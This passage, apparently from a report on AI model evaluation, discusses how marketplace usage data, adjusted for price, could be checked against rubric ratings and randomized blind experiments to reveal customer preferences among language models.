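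Usage could also reveal gaps in the ratings. If customers consistently pay more for one of two models with the same ability profile and similar speed, the rubrics may leave out something that matters to them. For roleplay, this could be a model's willingness to write certain content. The researchers could then write a new rubric and test whether it explains the choices of a different group of customers.

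Randomized experiments could show where usage data is trustworthy. They are too expensive to repeat for hundreds of models, but a marketplace already has usage data on that many. If usage shares, adjusted for price, rank the 13 models in an experiment in much the same order as the workers' results do, an analyst has some reason to trust usage shares for other models doing the same kind of work. If the orders differ, the analyst can check whether the models that rank higher in usage than in the experiment were cheaper, better known or set as the default.

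A marketplace could also run such an experiment itself, using some of the customers who already let software choose a model for them. With their consent, it could randomly assign a small share of their requests to models with similar general ability, charge the same price for each, and hide the models' names. It could record how often customers accept the answer or resend the request to another model. If these results vary with the second dimension but ordinary usage shares don't, price or exposure is probably hiding a real preference.
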